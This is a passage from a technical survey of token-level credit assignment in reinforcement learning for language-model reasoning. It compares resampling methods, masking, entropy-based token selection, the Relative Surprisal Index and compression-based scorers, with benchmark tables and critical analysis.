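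The VinePPO paper tested PPO's critic directly, using the average reward over 256 continuations as the reference value. The critic's predictions came within 0.05 of the reference at most 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO's estimates. Given five possible next steps sampled from the same prefix, the critic identified the best one at close to chance for most of training. This supports the suspicion that PPO assigns credit to individual tokens poorly in language models because its critic is inaccurate.

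Nine continuations can give imprecise value estimates, despite the 70–90% figure. If the true value is 0.5, the closest possible averages of nine right-or-wrong results are 4/9 and 5/9, and both miss by more than 0.05. The high figure must come from prefixes where the outcome is nearly settled and almost every continuation ends the same way. This fits the paper's finding that most steps barely change the chance of success.

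### What precision costs

Suppose that five of nine continuations succeed before a step and eight of nine succeed after it. The estimated credit is 3/9, or 0.33, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac{5}{9}\cdot\frac{4}{9}}{9} + \frac{\frac{8}{9}\cdot\frac{1}{9}}{9}} \approx 0.20$$

Even this large rise is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it could easily be luck. In the successful traces that He and Li measured, the average step raised the chance of success by about a tenth as much.

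Halving the standard error takes four times as many continuations. Resolving differences of 0.01 when the chance of success is near one half takes about 20,000 continuations per prefix, as calculated earlier. A trace of 1,000 tokens has about 1,000 prefixes, and the average continuation is 500 tokens long, so labelling every token would mean generating 10 billion tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues cite a speed of up to 5,000 tokens per second for a 7-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, labelling the trace would take 23 days. A trace ten times as long would have ten times as many prefixes, and its continuations would be ten times as long, so labelling it would take 100 times as long, or more than six years.

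VinePPO needs a manageable amount of compute because it measures whole steps and can use noisy estimates, relying on the average over many rollouts. Each training iteration still took up to twice as long as PPO's with the larger model and up to five times as long with the smaller one. But because its credit assignment was better, VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time with the larger model and one-third with the smaller. Those savings come from problems with fairly short solutions, and they may not carry over to traces of 20,000 tokens, where each continuation takes far more compute.

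### Critical tokens in wrong answers

Some researchers use sampling to look for where a solution goes wrong. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 continuations after every token of a wrong solution. They call a token critical if it is the first after which no continuation reaches the right answer and if, after each later token, fewer than 5% do. In one word problem, the critical token was "owed", and the model often reached the right answer if it wrote "paid" instead.

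They found a token that met both conditions in 199 of 200 wrong solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is weak evidence that single tokens are decisive, because the definition almost guarantees such a high count. Once a solution has settled on a wrong answer, no continuation succeeds, so some token must be the first to score zero.

The critical token differed from the token that people marked as the error in 65% of solutions to grade-school problems and 87% of solutions to competition problems. On the competition problems, it came before the marked error in 56 of 100 solutions and after it in 31. A model can commit to a bad approach before it writes anything false, and it can also make a mistake it could still recover from. A grader that looks for the first false statement would therefore often pick a different token from the critical one.

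Lin and colleagues then barred the critical token and made the model choose another at the same position. About 30% of single continuations succeeded, and the model solved more than 90% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) reports that, on 100 wrong solutions, replacing critical tokens selected by a different method raised accuracy significantly more than replacing random tokens.

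Replacing a token can turn a failure into a success even when the original token barely lowered the model's chance of success. Suppose the model writes "owed" 90% of the time at that position and then always fails, while the other words lead to success 30% of the time. Its chance of success before writing "owed" was only 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, so the token's advantage was −0.03. The replacement shows that a better choice was available, but the policy gradient penalizes "owed" only slightly because the model was already likely to fail.

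### Resampling forks and whole sentences

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for decisive tokens in both right and wrong answers. They had GPT-3.5 write one response to a question, then went through it token by token. At each position they tried every alternative token with a reasonably high probability under the model, and sampled a batch of continuations from each. This gave them a distribution of final answers for each token. They then averaged these distributions, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, to get one for each position. If the only outcomes are right and wrong, the token and position distributions correspond to $Q(s,a)$ and $V(s)$ respectively.

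The distribution often changed suddenly. On one question about an actress, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when nearly all the probability moved to the wrong answer, Mia Sara. To separate such jumps from noise, Bigelow and colleagues fitted statistical models of the curve with and without abrupt changes. They counted a jump as real when the evidence for at least one change was more than nine times as strong as the evidence for none. They found forks at expected places, such as the year in a sentence about the current date, but also at punctuation marks and at the choice between "that" and "who".

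Their averages weight each sampled continuation by its probability, although sampling already produces likely continuations more often. This biases the estimates towards the most likely continuations, so they may exaggerate how settled an outcome is.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences instead of tokens. They chose ten competition problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. At every sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept the sentence with 100 that replaced it. They discarded cases where the new sentence had a similar meaning to the original, then measured how much the distribution of final answers differed between the two groups. A trace averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so even this sentence-level analysis required generating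 roughly 30 million tokens per trace.

Sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which it went back to reconsider, had the largest effect, and calculations had a smaller one. Bogdan and colleagues also ran a test that takes less compute, in which they interrupted the trace after each sentence and forced the model to answer at once. In that test, calculations changed the answer most.

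One problem shows why the two tests disagree. The model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first counted four bits for each of the five digits, giving 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. In the 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which eventually produced the right answer, 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer showed no such rise, because the model had not yet done the conversion. The forced-answer test cuts off the text through which a plan affects the answer.

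These scores still need a sign before they can guide training. Bogdan and colleagues measured the change in answers with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the size of the change but not whether it favours the right answer. Resampling can also miss a sentence that mattered, because removing the first statement of a plan changes little if the model would have made the same plan two sentences later.

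### Masking a span in the finished text

All of these methods make the model write new text, which is the slow part. Khandoga and colleagues avoid this by leaving the rest of the solution in place. They replace one span, such as "23 + 45 = 68", with placeholder tokens and check how much less likely the model now finds the final answer:

$$I(s_k) = \log P_\theta(a \mid x, r) - \log P_\theta(a \mid x, r_{-s_k})$$

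Here $x$ is the problem, $r$ the reasoning, $r_{-s_k}$ the reasoning with span $s_k$ masked, and $a$ the solution's answer, right or wrong. The model processes the masked text in one pass without generating anything. Software finds up to ten spans per solution by detecting equations and sentence boundaries.

The scores determined the token weights in DAPO, with each span given a weight between 0.5 and 4 according to its rank within the range of scores in that solution. To test whether the scores were informative, one comparison used random weights and another inverted the scores so that the most important spans got the lowest weights. The table gives accuracy on grade-school problems after 500 training steps, averaged over three runs.

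| Model | Uniform weights (%) | Masking weights (%) | Random weights (%) | Inverted weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 83.4 | 84.3 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.6 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 85.3 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 78.2 | 78.9 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

Masking weights performed best and inverted weights worst for all three models. Masking weights beat uniform weights by only about one percentage point, and the gain was statistically significant at the final step only for Qwen2.5-3B. The inverted runs are good evidence that the ranking carries some useful information, but they don't prove that it captures cause and effect. Chains of calculations were 11 times as common among the highest-scoring spans as among low-scoring ones, and longer spans tended to score higher. A simple rule that gave more weight to lines of arithmetic might have worked as well.

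Masking added 32–74% to training time. It gave no benefit on code, where its best result was 53.7% of problems solved, compared with 54.2% for uniform weights. Khandoga and colleagues suggest this is because correct code depends on many parts at once, and because their software looked for arithmetic and so missed loops and conditions.

One of their examples reveals a problem with masking. A solution works out how many of 36 buffet dishes a man can eat if he avoids mango. The step that calculates one-sixth of 36 scores 806, the highest of all. The final subtraction, "36 − 10 + 2 = 28", scores 102, the lowest, although it produces the answer. Khandoga and colleagues explain that the subtraction is mechanical once the earlier numbers are known. A simpler explanation is that the next line says "Oliver can eat 28 dishes", so the model can still read the answer there. (A log-probability for a two-digit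 answer could not plausibly fall by 806, so the scores are best treated as a ranking.)

The paper also identifies "distractors", the 3.5% of spans whose removal makes the answer more likely. Distractors were more common in correct solutions, at about 4.9% of spans, than in wrong ones, at 3.2%. Because 76% of distractors occurred in wrong solutions, the paper suggests that wordy reasoning goes with failure, but wrong solutions supplied 83% of all the spans. A distractor in a wrong solution also made the wrong answer less likely, which may be a good thing.

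### What deletion, substitution and resampling measure

The three kinds of change can give very different results for the same token. The table shows the result of each for the first "68" in the invented trace, where the model might have written "58" instead.

| Change | What stays the same | Effect of the first "68" |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it from the finished text | All the other text | Small, because the next sentence repeats it |
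| Substitute "58" and let the model continue | Only the text before it | 0.88 − 0.08 = 0.80 |
| Resample the token and let the model continue | Only the text before it | 0.88 − 0.80 = 0.08 |

Deletion measures how much the final answer relies on a token when the rest of the text is already there. It suits methods for shortening text, such as greedy pruning, which applies it repeatedly. It measures credit poorly because it ignores how the token influenced what the model wrote next. For example, deleting a plan may barely change the answer if the steps that carry it out are still in the text. Deletion also creates text unlike what the model normally reads, a problem Khandoga and colleagues acknowledge with their placeholders.

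Bogdan and colleagues blocked later tokens from drawing on a chosen sentence, a form of deletion inside the model. They compared the effect on each later sentence with the effect measured by resampling. The two agreed in direction for 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. Some disagreement is expected because blocking captures a sentence's direct influence, while resampling also includes its influence through other sentences.

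Substitution shows whether the model could have done better or worse at that point, while resampling estimates the advantage, which training needs. Bogdan and colleagues discard resampled text that matches the original, so they are again comparing the original with its alternatives. For "68" this would give 0.80, but only about 10 of every 100 draws would be usable.

### Feeding the text back in does not restore the exact state

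Sampling methods such as VinePPO return to a prefix by feeding its text back into the model. This restores the model's state only approximately, because computers round the results of arithmetic, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on which other requests the processor is handling and on whether the model processes the prefix all at once or generates it token by token. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the continuation may then differ too.

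Matteson measured the consequences on grade-school problems, at positions where the model's top two choices were close. He estimated each token's credit three times with the same random seeds: twice from the model's saved state and once by feeding the text back in. Feeding the text back in changed whether the credit was positive, negative or zero in 34–49% of usable cases, compared with 9–23% for two runs from the saved state.

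Most of these changes were between zero and a small positive or negative credit. Full reversals of sign made up at most 6.2% of cases, and the differences showed no clear bias in either direction. They should therefore have little effect on a method that averages over many tokens and rollouts, as VinePPO does, but they affect a method that lists critical tokens more. When Matteson selected tokens whose estimated credit was at least 0.5 in size, the list from the saved state and the list from the text shared 68% of their combined entries in the main experiment, compared with 84% for two lists from the saved state.

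Software that always adds numbers in the same order removed the problem, though it runs somewhat slower. In a test on 395 positions, all three runs gave identical results. Identical results can still be inaccurate. The main experiment used four continuations for each of the two tokens it compared, which gives a standard error of up to 0.35 even if the software restores the state exactly.

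## Labels from the model's uncertainty

A model computes a probability for every possible next token each time it writes one, so measuring its uncertainty takes almost no extra computation. Many methods therefore use uncertainty to guess which tokens matter, instead of generating new text to measure each token's effect.

Entropy and surprisal are two such measures. Another is the top-two margin, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The table shows all three for a position with low uncertainty and one with high uncertainty, with three possible tokens at each.

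| | Confident position | Undecided position |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.15 | 1.08 |
| Surprisal of each token (nats) | 0.03, 3.91, 4.61 | 0.92, 1.05, 1.39 |
| Top-two margin | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The margin, like entropy, is the same whichever token the model writes. Some methods weight the update by the margin, but most of the research uses entropy.

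### Where reasoning models are uncertain

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer AIME problems and measured the entropy of more than a million tokens. Just over half had entropy below 0.01 nats, which means about 99.9% confidence in a choice between two tokens. Only 20% had entropy above 0.672 nats, slightly less than the 0.693 of a fair coin toss.

Wang and colleagues then averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times. Connectives such as "however", "because", "thus" and "wait" had high averages, as did "suppose" and "assume". Word endings, code fragments and pieces of mathematical expressions had low averages. They call high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because they think the reasoning can branch there.

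Which words appear on the list depends on how uncertainty is measured. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) finds that the top 1% of tokens by entropy are mostly "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while the 1% with the lowest probability include "Wait", "But" and "Perhaps". Wang and colleagues averaged by word, which favours words that are fairly uncertain wherever they occur and may explain part of the difference.

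Many high-entropy tokens reflect a choice of phrasing rather than a decision about the reasoning. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that most planning tokens, which set the strategy of a solution, have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens are planning tokens. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model that is uncertain between "company" and "company's". It proposes sampling continuations to check whether the choice matters, but this requires the extra computation that using entropy was meant to avoid. TokenProbe, a method for shortening reasoning, even treats low-confidence tokens as redundant.

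Wang and colleagues tested the forking idea by changing the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. They set one temperature for positions with entropy above 0.672 nats and another for the rest. Lowering the temperature at the high-entropy positions reduced AIME accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions worked much better than raising it at the other positions, where the increase could make the model write nonsense.

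Much of this follows from the definition of entropy. Lowering the temperature where the model is already 99.9% certain could hardly do harm, because it changes almost nothing. Raising it there mostly adds mistakes. At a temperature of 2, a token with probability 0.99 against one alternative drops to 0.91, and a trace of 10,000 tokens has about 8,000 low-entropy positions where something similar could happen. The more interesting result is that lowering the temperature at uncertain positions made the model worse, so always choosing the most likely token there is not the best policy.

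### The 80/20 study

The main experiment trained models on the uncertain tokens alone. Wang and colleagues kept DAPO as it was, except that only the top 20% of tokens in each batch by entropy contributed to the update:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i L_i}\sum_i \sum_t \mathbb{1}[H_{i,t} \ge \tau]\; C_{i,t}$$

Here $C_{i,t}$ is again PPO's clipped term, $H_{i,t}$ is the entropy at that position, and $\tau$ is the entropy cutoff for the top 20% of tokens in the batch. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for those tokens and 0 for the others. The models trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks.

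| Base model | Tokens used | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | All | 55.8 | 45.6 | 66.6 | 5,849 |
| Qwen3-32B | Top 20% | 63.5 | 56.7 | 70.7 | 7,227 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 45.2 | 38.1 | 61.4 | 4,752 |
| Qwen3-14B | Top 20% | 50.4 | 42.9 | 64.4 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 33.3 | 25.4 | 53.7 | 4,022 |
| Qwen3-8B | Top 20% | 34.6 | 26.3 | 54.2 | 5,508 |

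Discarding 80% of the tokens did not hurt the 8-billion-parameter model's performance, and it improved the performance of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although it had trained only on mathematics. Responses became 24–61% longer, so some of the gain may come from the models learning to write more before answering. When Wang and colleagues raised the length limit for the 32-billion-parameter model to 29,696 tokens, its AIME 2024 score rose further, to 68.1%.

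Their explanation is that training on the top 20% of tokens kept the model trying different approaches, because its overall entropy stayed higher than with 10%, 50% or 100%. The share made little difference to accuracy, except that on the larger models 100% was clearly worse than 20%, and 10% was slightly worse.

The reverse experiment, training Qwen3-8B on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy, greatly reduced performance. A smaller model learned more from such tokens. In *GMTS*, Lv, Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the bottom 80% and reached an average of 35.8%, compared with 13.0% before training and 41.1% when training on all tokens, so the bottom 80% retained about four-fifths of the gain. This is plausible because the bottom 80% includes many real choices. A choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% has an entropy of only 0.33 nats.

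In the invented trace, a cutoff of 0.672 would keep "So", at 0.673 nats, and drop "68" and "Wait". Of these three tokens, training would use only "So", the one that did not affect the answer.

### Twenty percent at random

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* tests whether a model trained on only 20% of its tokens does well because those tokens are special or because any 20% would work. Qwen3-8B trained on a fresh random 20% of the tokens reached 42.6% average accuracy, compared with 43.6% when trained on all of them.

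The statistics of averaging make this less surprising. Each update is an average over tokens, and a random sample gives the same average, apart from some extra noise. If the sample keeps each of $T$ tokens with probability $p$, the expected squared error is about

$$\frac{1-p}{pT}\,\bar V$$

where $\bar V$ is the average squared size of one token's gradient. At $p = 0.2$ this is $4\bar V/T$, which shrinks as the batch grows. A batch contains a great many tokens.

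The random result came from quick runs on 40% of the training data, scored on samples from the benchmarks. The paper repeats the comparison with the full data and adds a run on the 20% of tokens with the highest next-token entropy. The anchors and explorers in the table come from a different measure, explained below.

| Tokens used | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | Average of four benchmarks (%) | Spread of the average |
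|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.8 | 71.8 | 34.4 | ±0.5 |
| Random 20% | 8.1 | 70.9 | 33.7 | ±0.7 |
| Highest 20% by next-token entropy | 1.8 | 74.4 | 34.4 | ±1.1 |
| Anchors (20%) | 5.6 | 66.4 | 31.7 | ±0.4 |
| Explorers (20%), all eight runs | 4.6 | 46.8 | 22.1 | ±10.6 |
| Explorers (20%), three surviving runs | 12.3 | 71.0 | 35.8 | ±0.8 |

Training on only high-entropy tokens matched the average score from training on all tokens, and beat the random subset by less than the spread between runs. On AIME, it scored 1.8%, against 5.8% for all tokens, the opposite of what the 80/20 study would predict for hard problems. I would not treat this gap as settled, however, because training on the random subset raised the AIME score by more than two points.

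The control weakens one inference from the 80/20 study, that a fifth of the tokens must be the important ones if training on them alone matches full training. It does not contradict the gains at 14 and 32 billion parameters, because *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* has no high-entropy runs at those sizes. At 8 billion, Wang and colleagues themselves found a gain of only half a point. The training also differed a great deal. The control runs used different problems, capped responses at 8,192 tokens and omitted dynamic sampling. Trained on all tokens, the same base model scored 5.8% on AIME in one study and 33.3% on AIME 2024 in the other. Wang and colleagues also divided the update by the total number of tokens, while the control runs divided it by the number of selected tokens, which makes the raw update five times as large.

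Training on low-entropy tokens worked worse than training on random ones. In the control experiments, training on only the 20% of tokens with the lowest next-token entropy left accuracy near zero on most benchmarks and shrank responses to almost nothing. Position does not explain the results either, since training on the first 20% of each response largely failed and training on the last 20% fell well short of training on all tokens.

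*Entropy Is Not Enough* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compared high-entropy tokens with random ones, and its results favoured entropy more. On AIME 2024, training on the top 10% or 20% of tokens by entropy beat training on all tokens, and high-entropy tokens beat random ones at every share tested. The advantage nearly vanished on problems with images, where a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 56.5% with the top 20% and 57.1% with all tokens. Jin and colleagues traced this to tokens that depend on the image. Seeing the image often makes the model certain of what to write, so these tokens have low entropy, and the top 20% by entropy missed 41% of the tokens that changed most when noise blurred the image.

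Several papers, including *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026), compare their own methods with the top-20% rule as a baseline. The table gives the change in average accuracy when training used the top 20% of tokens instead of all of them. Each study used its own benchmarks.

| Study | Model | Compared with | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | DAPO | +4.1 |
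| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | DAPO | +3.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | DAPO | +0.5 |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | Qwen3-8B | DAPO | 0.0 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | GRPO | +3.0 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 0.0 |
| Lv, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | +0.8 |
| Lv, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | −0.7 |
| Lv, Zheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | GRPO | −0.5 |
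| Lv, Zhang and Zhang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO | −3.0 |
| Lv, Zhang and Zhang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DAPO | +0.3 |
| Lv, Zhang and Zhang | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GRPO | +0.8 |
| Lv, Zhang and Zhang | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DAPO | −1.1 |

For models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, the average change is almost exactly zero. The evidence for the rule therefore comes from the two larger models in the original study.

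### Attention entropy: anchors and explorers

The anchors and explorers come from a different kind of entropy. When a language model processes a position, it draws on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, which gives each of them a weight. The weights add up to 1. Attention entropy measures how widely they spread:

$$H^{\text{attn}}_t = -\frac{1}{\log N_t}\sum_{j} a_{t,j}\log a_{t,j}$$

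Here $a_{t,j}$ is the weight on position $j$, averaged over the attention heads in one layer, and $N_t$ is the number of positions the model can attend to. With 1,000 such positions, the measure is 1 if the weight is spread equally over all of them and 0.33 if it is spread equally over ten. Anchors are the 20% of tokens in each response with the lowest attention entropy, and explorers are the 20% with the highest.

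Attention entropy correlated only weakly with uncertainty about the next token (−0.19 across 97,995 tokens). For example, the model tended to be uncertain when it chose "Wait" or "Maybe" but attended to few positions, while it attended to many for predictable tokens such as "divide" and "minus".

Training on anchors alone was stable but levelled off early. Training on explorers alone collapsed in five of eight runs, on average around step 22, and responses often shrank to a few words. The three runs that did not collapse reached 12.3% on AIME, about twice the score from training on all tokens. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* treats this as a sign that explorers contain a useful signal for hard problems, not as a fair comparison of methods. That caution is right, because counting only the runs that did not collapse would make almost any unstable method look better than it is.

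Keeping every token and changing the tokens' weights during training worked better. One schedule favoured anchors early and explorers later, and raised the average from 34.4% to 37.2%. The paper attributes the gain to the model needing a stable start before it can use the explorers. But reversing the schedule gave 36.9%, so the order hardly affected the average. It did affect the AIME score, which was 9.8% with the original schedule and 3.8% with the reverse.

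### Why uncertain tokens move the model more

The link between high entropy and large gradients follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose the model wrote a token with probability $p$, and the other tokens had probabilities $p_j$. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the raw scores is $1-p$ for the chosen token and $-p_j$ for each of the others, so its size is

$$G = \sqrt{(1-p)^2 + \sum_j p_j^2}$$

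Write $\varepsilon$ for $1-p$, the probability of all the other tokens together. $G$ then lies between $\varepsilon$ and $1.41\,\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon$ is small, the entropy is approximately

$$H \approx \varepsilon\,(1 - \log \varepsilon + H_{\text{rest}})$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy among the other tokens. Both quantities shrink with $\varepsilon$. With a single alternative, cutting $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.0001 makes the gradient 100 times smaller and the entropy 55 times smaller. Lv, Zhang and Zhang prove that the ratio of their logarithms approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.

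Training changes the model mostly at uncertain positions, even when nobody selects them. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a model on 2,048 tokens of mathematics before and after 200 steps of reinforcement learning. The rank correlation between a token's entropy and how much training changed the model at that token was 0.95, and the 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the change. These results don't show whether the change was useful.

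Entropy leaves out the other part of the gradient, the advantage, which can differ between rollouts. Lv, Zhang and Zhang's gradient-magnitude selection accounts for this by scoring each token as

$$\delta_{i,t} = |H_{i,t}\,\omega_{i,t}|$$

where $\omega_{i,t}$ is the advantage after clipping and any drift penalty. The method trains on the top 20% by this score and needs no extra passes through the model.

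On mathematics, the method beat entropy selection by 1.3 to 3.4 points with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Its gains over training on all tokens were smaller, from 0.4 to 2.1 points. Every run used the same random seed, so we can't tell how much these differences vary by chance. The method keeps the largest terms of a sum, which gives a result close to the full sum, so it should probably imitate training on all tokens more than improve on it.

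### The Relative Surprisal Index

Entropy ignores which token the model wrote. The score from Lv, Zheng and colleagues that compares a token's surprisal with the entropy of its position is called the Relative Surprisal Index, or RSI:

$$\text{RSI} = 1 + \frac{\log \pi(a \mid s)}{H(s)}$$

The three tokens score 0.80, −24.4 and −28.9 at the confident position in the first table, and 0.15, 0.03 and −0.28 at the undecided position.

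The sign of the RSI also determines whether reinforcing a token makes the model more certain at that position (positive) or less certain (negative). If an update slightly raises the chosen token's raw score, the size of the token's gradient falls by a fraction proportional to $p$, and the entropy falls by a fraction proportional to $p \times \text{RSI}$. Lv, Zheng and colleagues state this as a theorem in which the proportional change in gradient size divided by the proportional change in entropy equals 1/RSI.

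The RSI method keeps tokens whose RSI falls between −6 and an upper bound of 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8, depending on the model. The table gives average accuracy on AIME and AMC, another American school mathematics competition. The low-probability method reduces the influence of unlikely tokens.

| Model | GRPO (%) | Top 20% by entropy (%) | Low-probability method (%) | RSI selection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
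| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.2 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.5 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.1 | 29.9 | 28.9 | 31.2 |

The gains are sensitive to the upper bound. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 31.2% with a bound of 0.8, 29.1% with 0.9 and 30.1% with 0.95. This fall and rise looks partly like noise, and picking the best bound for each model on the test problems inflates the gain. Almost all the improvement came from AMC, while AIME scores rose by less than a point.

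It is also unclear why the upper bound helps. With two possible tokens, a bound of 0.95 removes the likelier one only if the other has a probability below about six in a billion. A token that certain contributes almost nothing to the gradient, yet removing the bound lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 14.3% to 12.6%. The bound may help because the method averages over the tokens it keeps, so dropping near-certain tokens gives the others more weight.

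The lower bound on RSI can discard real mistakes. In the invented trace, it discards the incorrect "58", which has an RSI of −6.08, even though that token lowers the chance of success by 0.72. The correct "68" has an RSI of 0.68 and is kept.

### Crossing uncertainty with success and failure

These scores don't show whether uncertain tokens matter more in right answers or in wrong ones. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) finds that failed responses keep higher entropy across six training objectives and two model sizes, so applying the 80/20 rule with a single cutoff for the whole batch will tend to select a larger share of tokens from wrong answers than from right ones.

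He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, started from a limit on how much a token can reveal about the outcome. Their ideal credit compares a token's probability with what it would be among responses known to have succeeded. In the invented trace, "68" has probability 0.90 overall and 0.99 among successes, while "So" has 0.60 in both cases. They prove that the information the next token $a_t$ carries about the reward $R$, given the prefix, cannot exceed the entropy:

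$$I(a_t; R \mid s_t) \le H(s_t)$$

Entropy limits the forking value in a similar way. A right-or-wrong reward contains at most 0.693 nats of information, so entropy above that level doesn't raise the maximum credit a token can receive. Nearly all the tokens that the 80/20 rule selects have entropy near or above that level.

He and colleagues then split tokens by whether the response was right or wrong, and by whether the entropy was above or below the group's average. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one of these sets at a time.

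| Tokens used | Result on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| High entropy, right answers | Accuracy and the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts both kept rising |
| Low entropy, right answers | Took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy, and solved 12% fewer problems in 32 attempts |
| High entropy, wrong answers | Learned about 1.5 times as fast as from low-entropy tokens in wrong answers, with higher final accuracy |
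| Low entropy, wrong answers | Improved, but levelled off sooner |

Reinforcing the low-entropy tokens of correct answers made the model's entropy collapse. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training. The model learns more slowly from low-entropy tokens partly because their gradients are smaller, but the loss of variety is a separate problem.

Yeo and colleagues agree about right answers, but for wrong answers they want to penalize the confident tokens most. They took right and wrong responses to 20 problems, found 32-token windows of high and low entropy, and sampled 64 continuations from just before each window. With Qwen3-8B, continuations of wrong responses succeeded 15.9% of the time when they started before high-entropy windows and 3.2% when they started before low-entropy ones. They conclude that the model can still reach the right answer from uncertain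 passages, so heavy penalties there would discourage it from trying alternatives.

Their numbers can also support putting more of the blame on the uncertain tokens, if blame is judged by advantage. If the chance of success was already 3.2% before the confident window, that window could have lowered it by at most 3.2 percentage points, whereas the uncertain window could have lowered it by up to 15.9. However, Yeo and colleagues also found that responses could recover from the confident windows once the model departed from its usual continuation. This resembles the word problem where the model nearly always wrote "owed", a token whose advantage could be only slightly negative even though a better choice was available.

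Both teams built their view into a training method. HAPO, by He and colleagues, strengthens the update at uncertain positions in both right and wrong answers. It averaged 48.6% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for GRPO. EAPO, by Yeo and colleagues, strengthens the update at uncertain positions in right answers and at confident positions in wrong ones. In Yeo and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, EAPO averaged 34.0%, while HAPO and GRPO both averaged 26.8%.

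## Labels from scoring the finished text

Entropy and surprisal describe a token position using only the text up to that point. Other methods score each token after the trace is complete, using the text before and after it. Their tools come from prompt compression, which shortens a long input to save computation while keeping the information in it.

### A scorer trained on meeting transcripts

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMLingua-2*, trained a small model to predict which words of a text to keep. It is an encoder, a network that processes the whole text at once, so a word's score can depend on what follows it as well as on what precedes it. The encoder turns word $i$ into a vector $h_i$, and a final layer turns that into two probabilities:

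$$(p_i^{\text{keep}},\ p_i^{\text{discard}}) = \text{softmax}(W h_i + b)$$

The method shortens a text to a given length by keeping the words with the highest $p^{\text{keep}}$ in their original order. Liu and colleagues turn the same scores into labels by calling a token significant if its score is at least a threshold, which was 0.5 in their best run. Their training reward, BINGO, penalizes tokens below the threshold.

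Pan and colleagues used GPT-4 to produce the training labels. They cut 5,169 transcripts of council meetings from MeetingBank into pieces of at most 512 tokens. They told GPT-4 to make each piece as short as possible by removing unimportant words, while keeping enough information to reconstruct the original. GPT-4 removed about 60% of the tokens and tended to keep nouns, adjectives and numerals. Software then matched the shortened text to the original and marked each word as kept or discarded. The encoder learned to predict those marks.

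A high score therefore means that GPT-4 would probably have kept the word when shortening a meeting record. The training did not test whether a model could still solve a problem. Pan and colleagues describe training LLMLingua-2 as an ordinary classifier on GPT-4's labels, which gives no reason to assume that scores rise with information about the answer. Liu and colleagues state instead that it learned from an information-bottleneck objective, which would favour tokens that are informative about the answer. The scorer also has no access to the correct answer. In the invented trace, a mistaken "58" would probably score as high as "68", since both are numbers in the same place.

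### Does it carry over to mathematics?

Pan and colleagues tested their model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They compressed the worked examples in a prompt, then had GPT-3.5 solve new problems with the shortened prompt.

| Worked examples in the prompt | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,366 | 78.9 |
| Compressed | 457 | 79.1 |
| Compressed further | 178 | 77.8 |
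| None | 11 | 48.8 |

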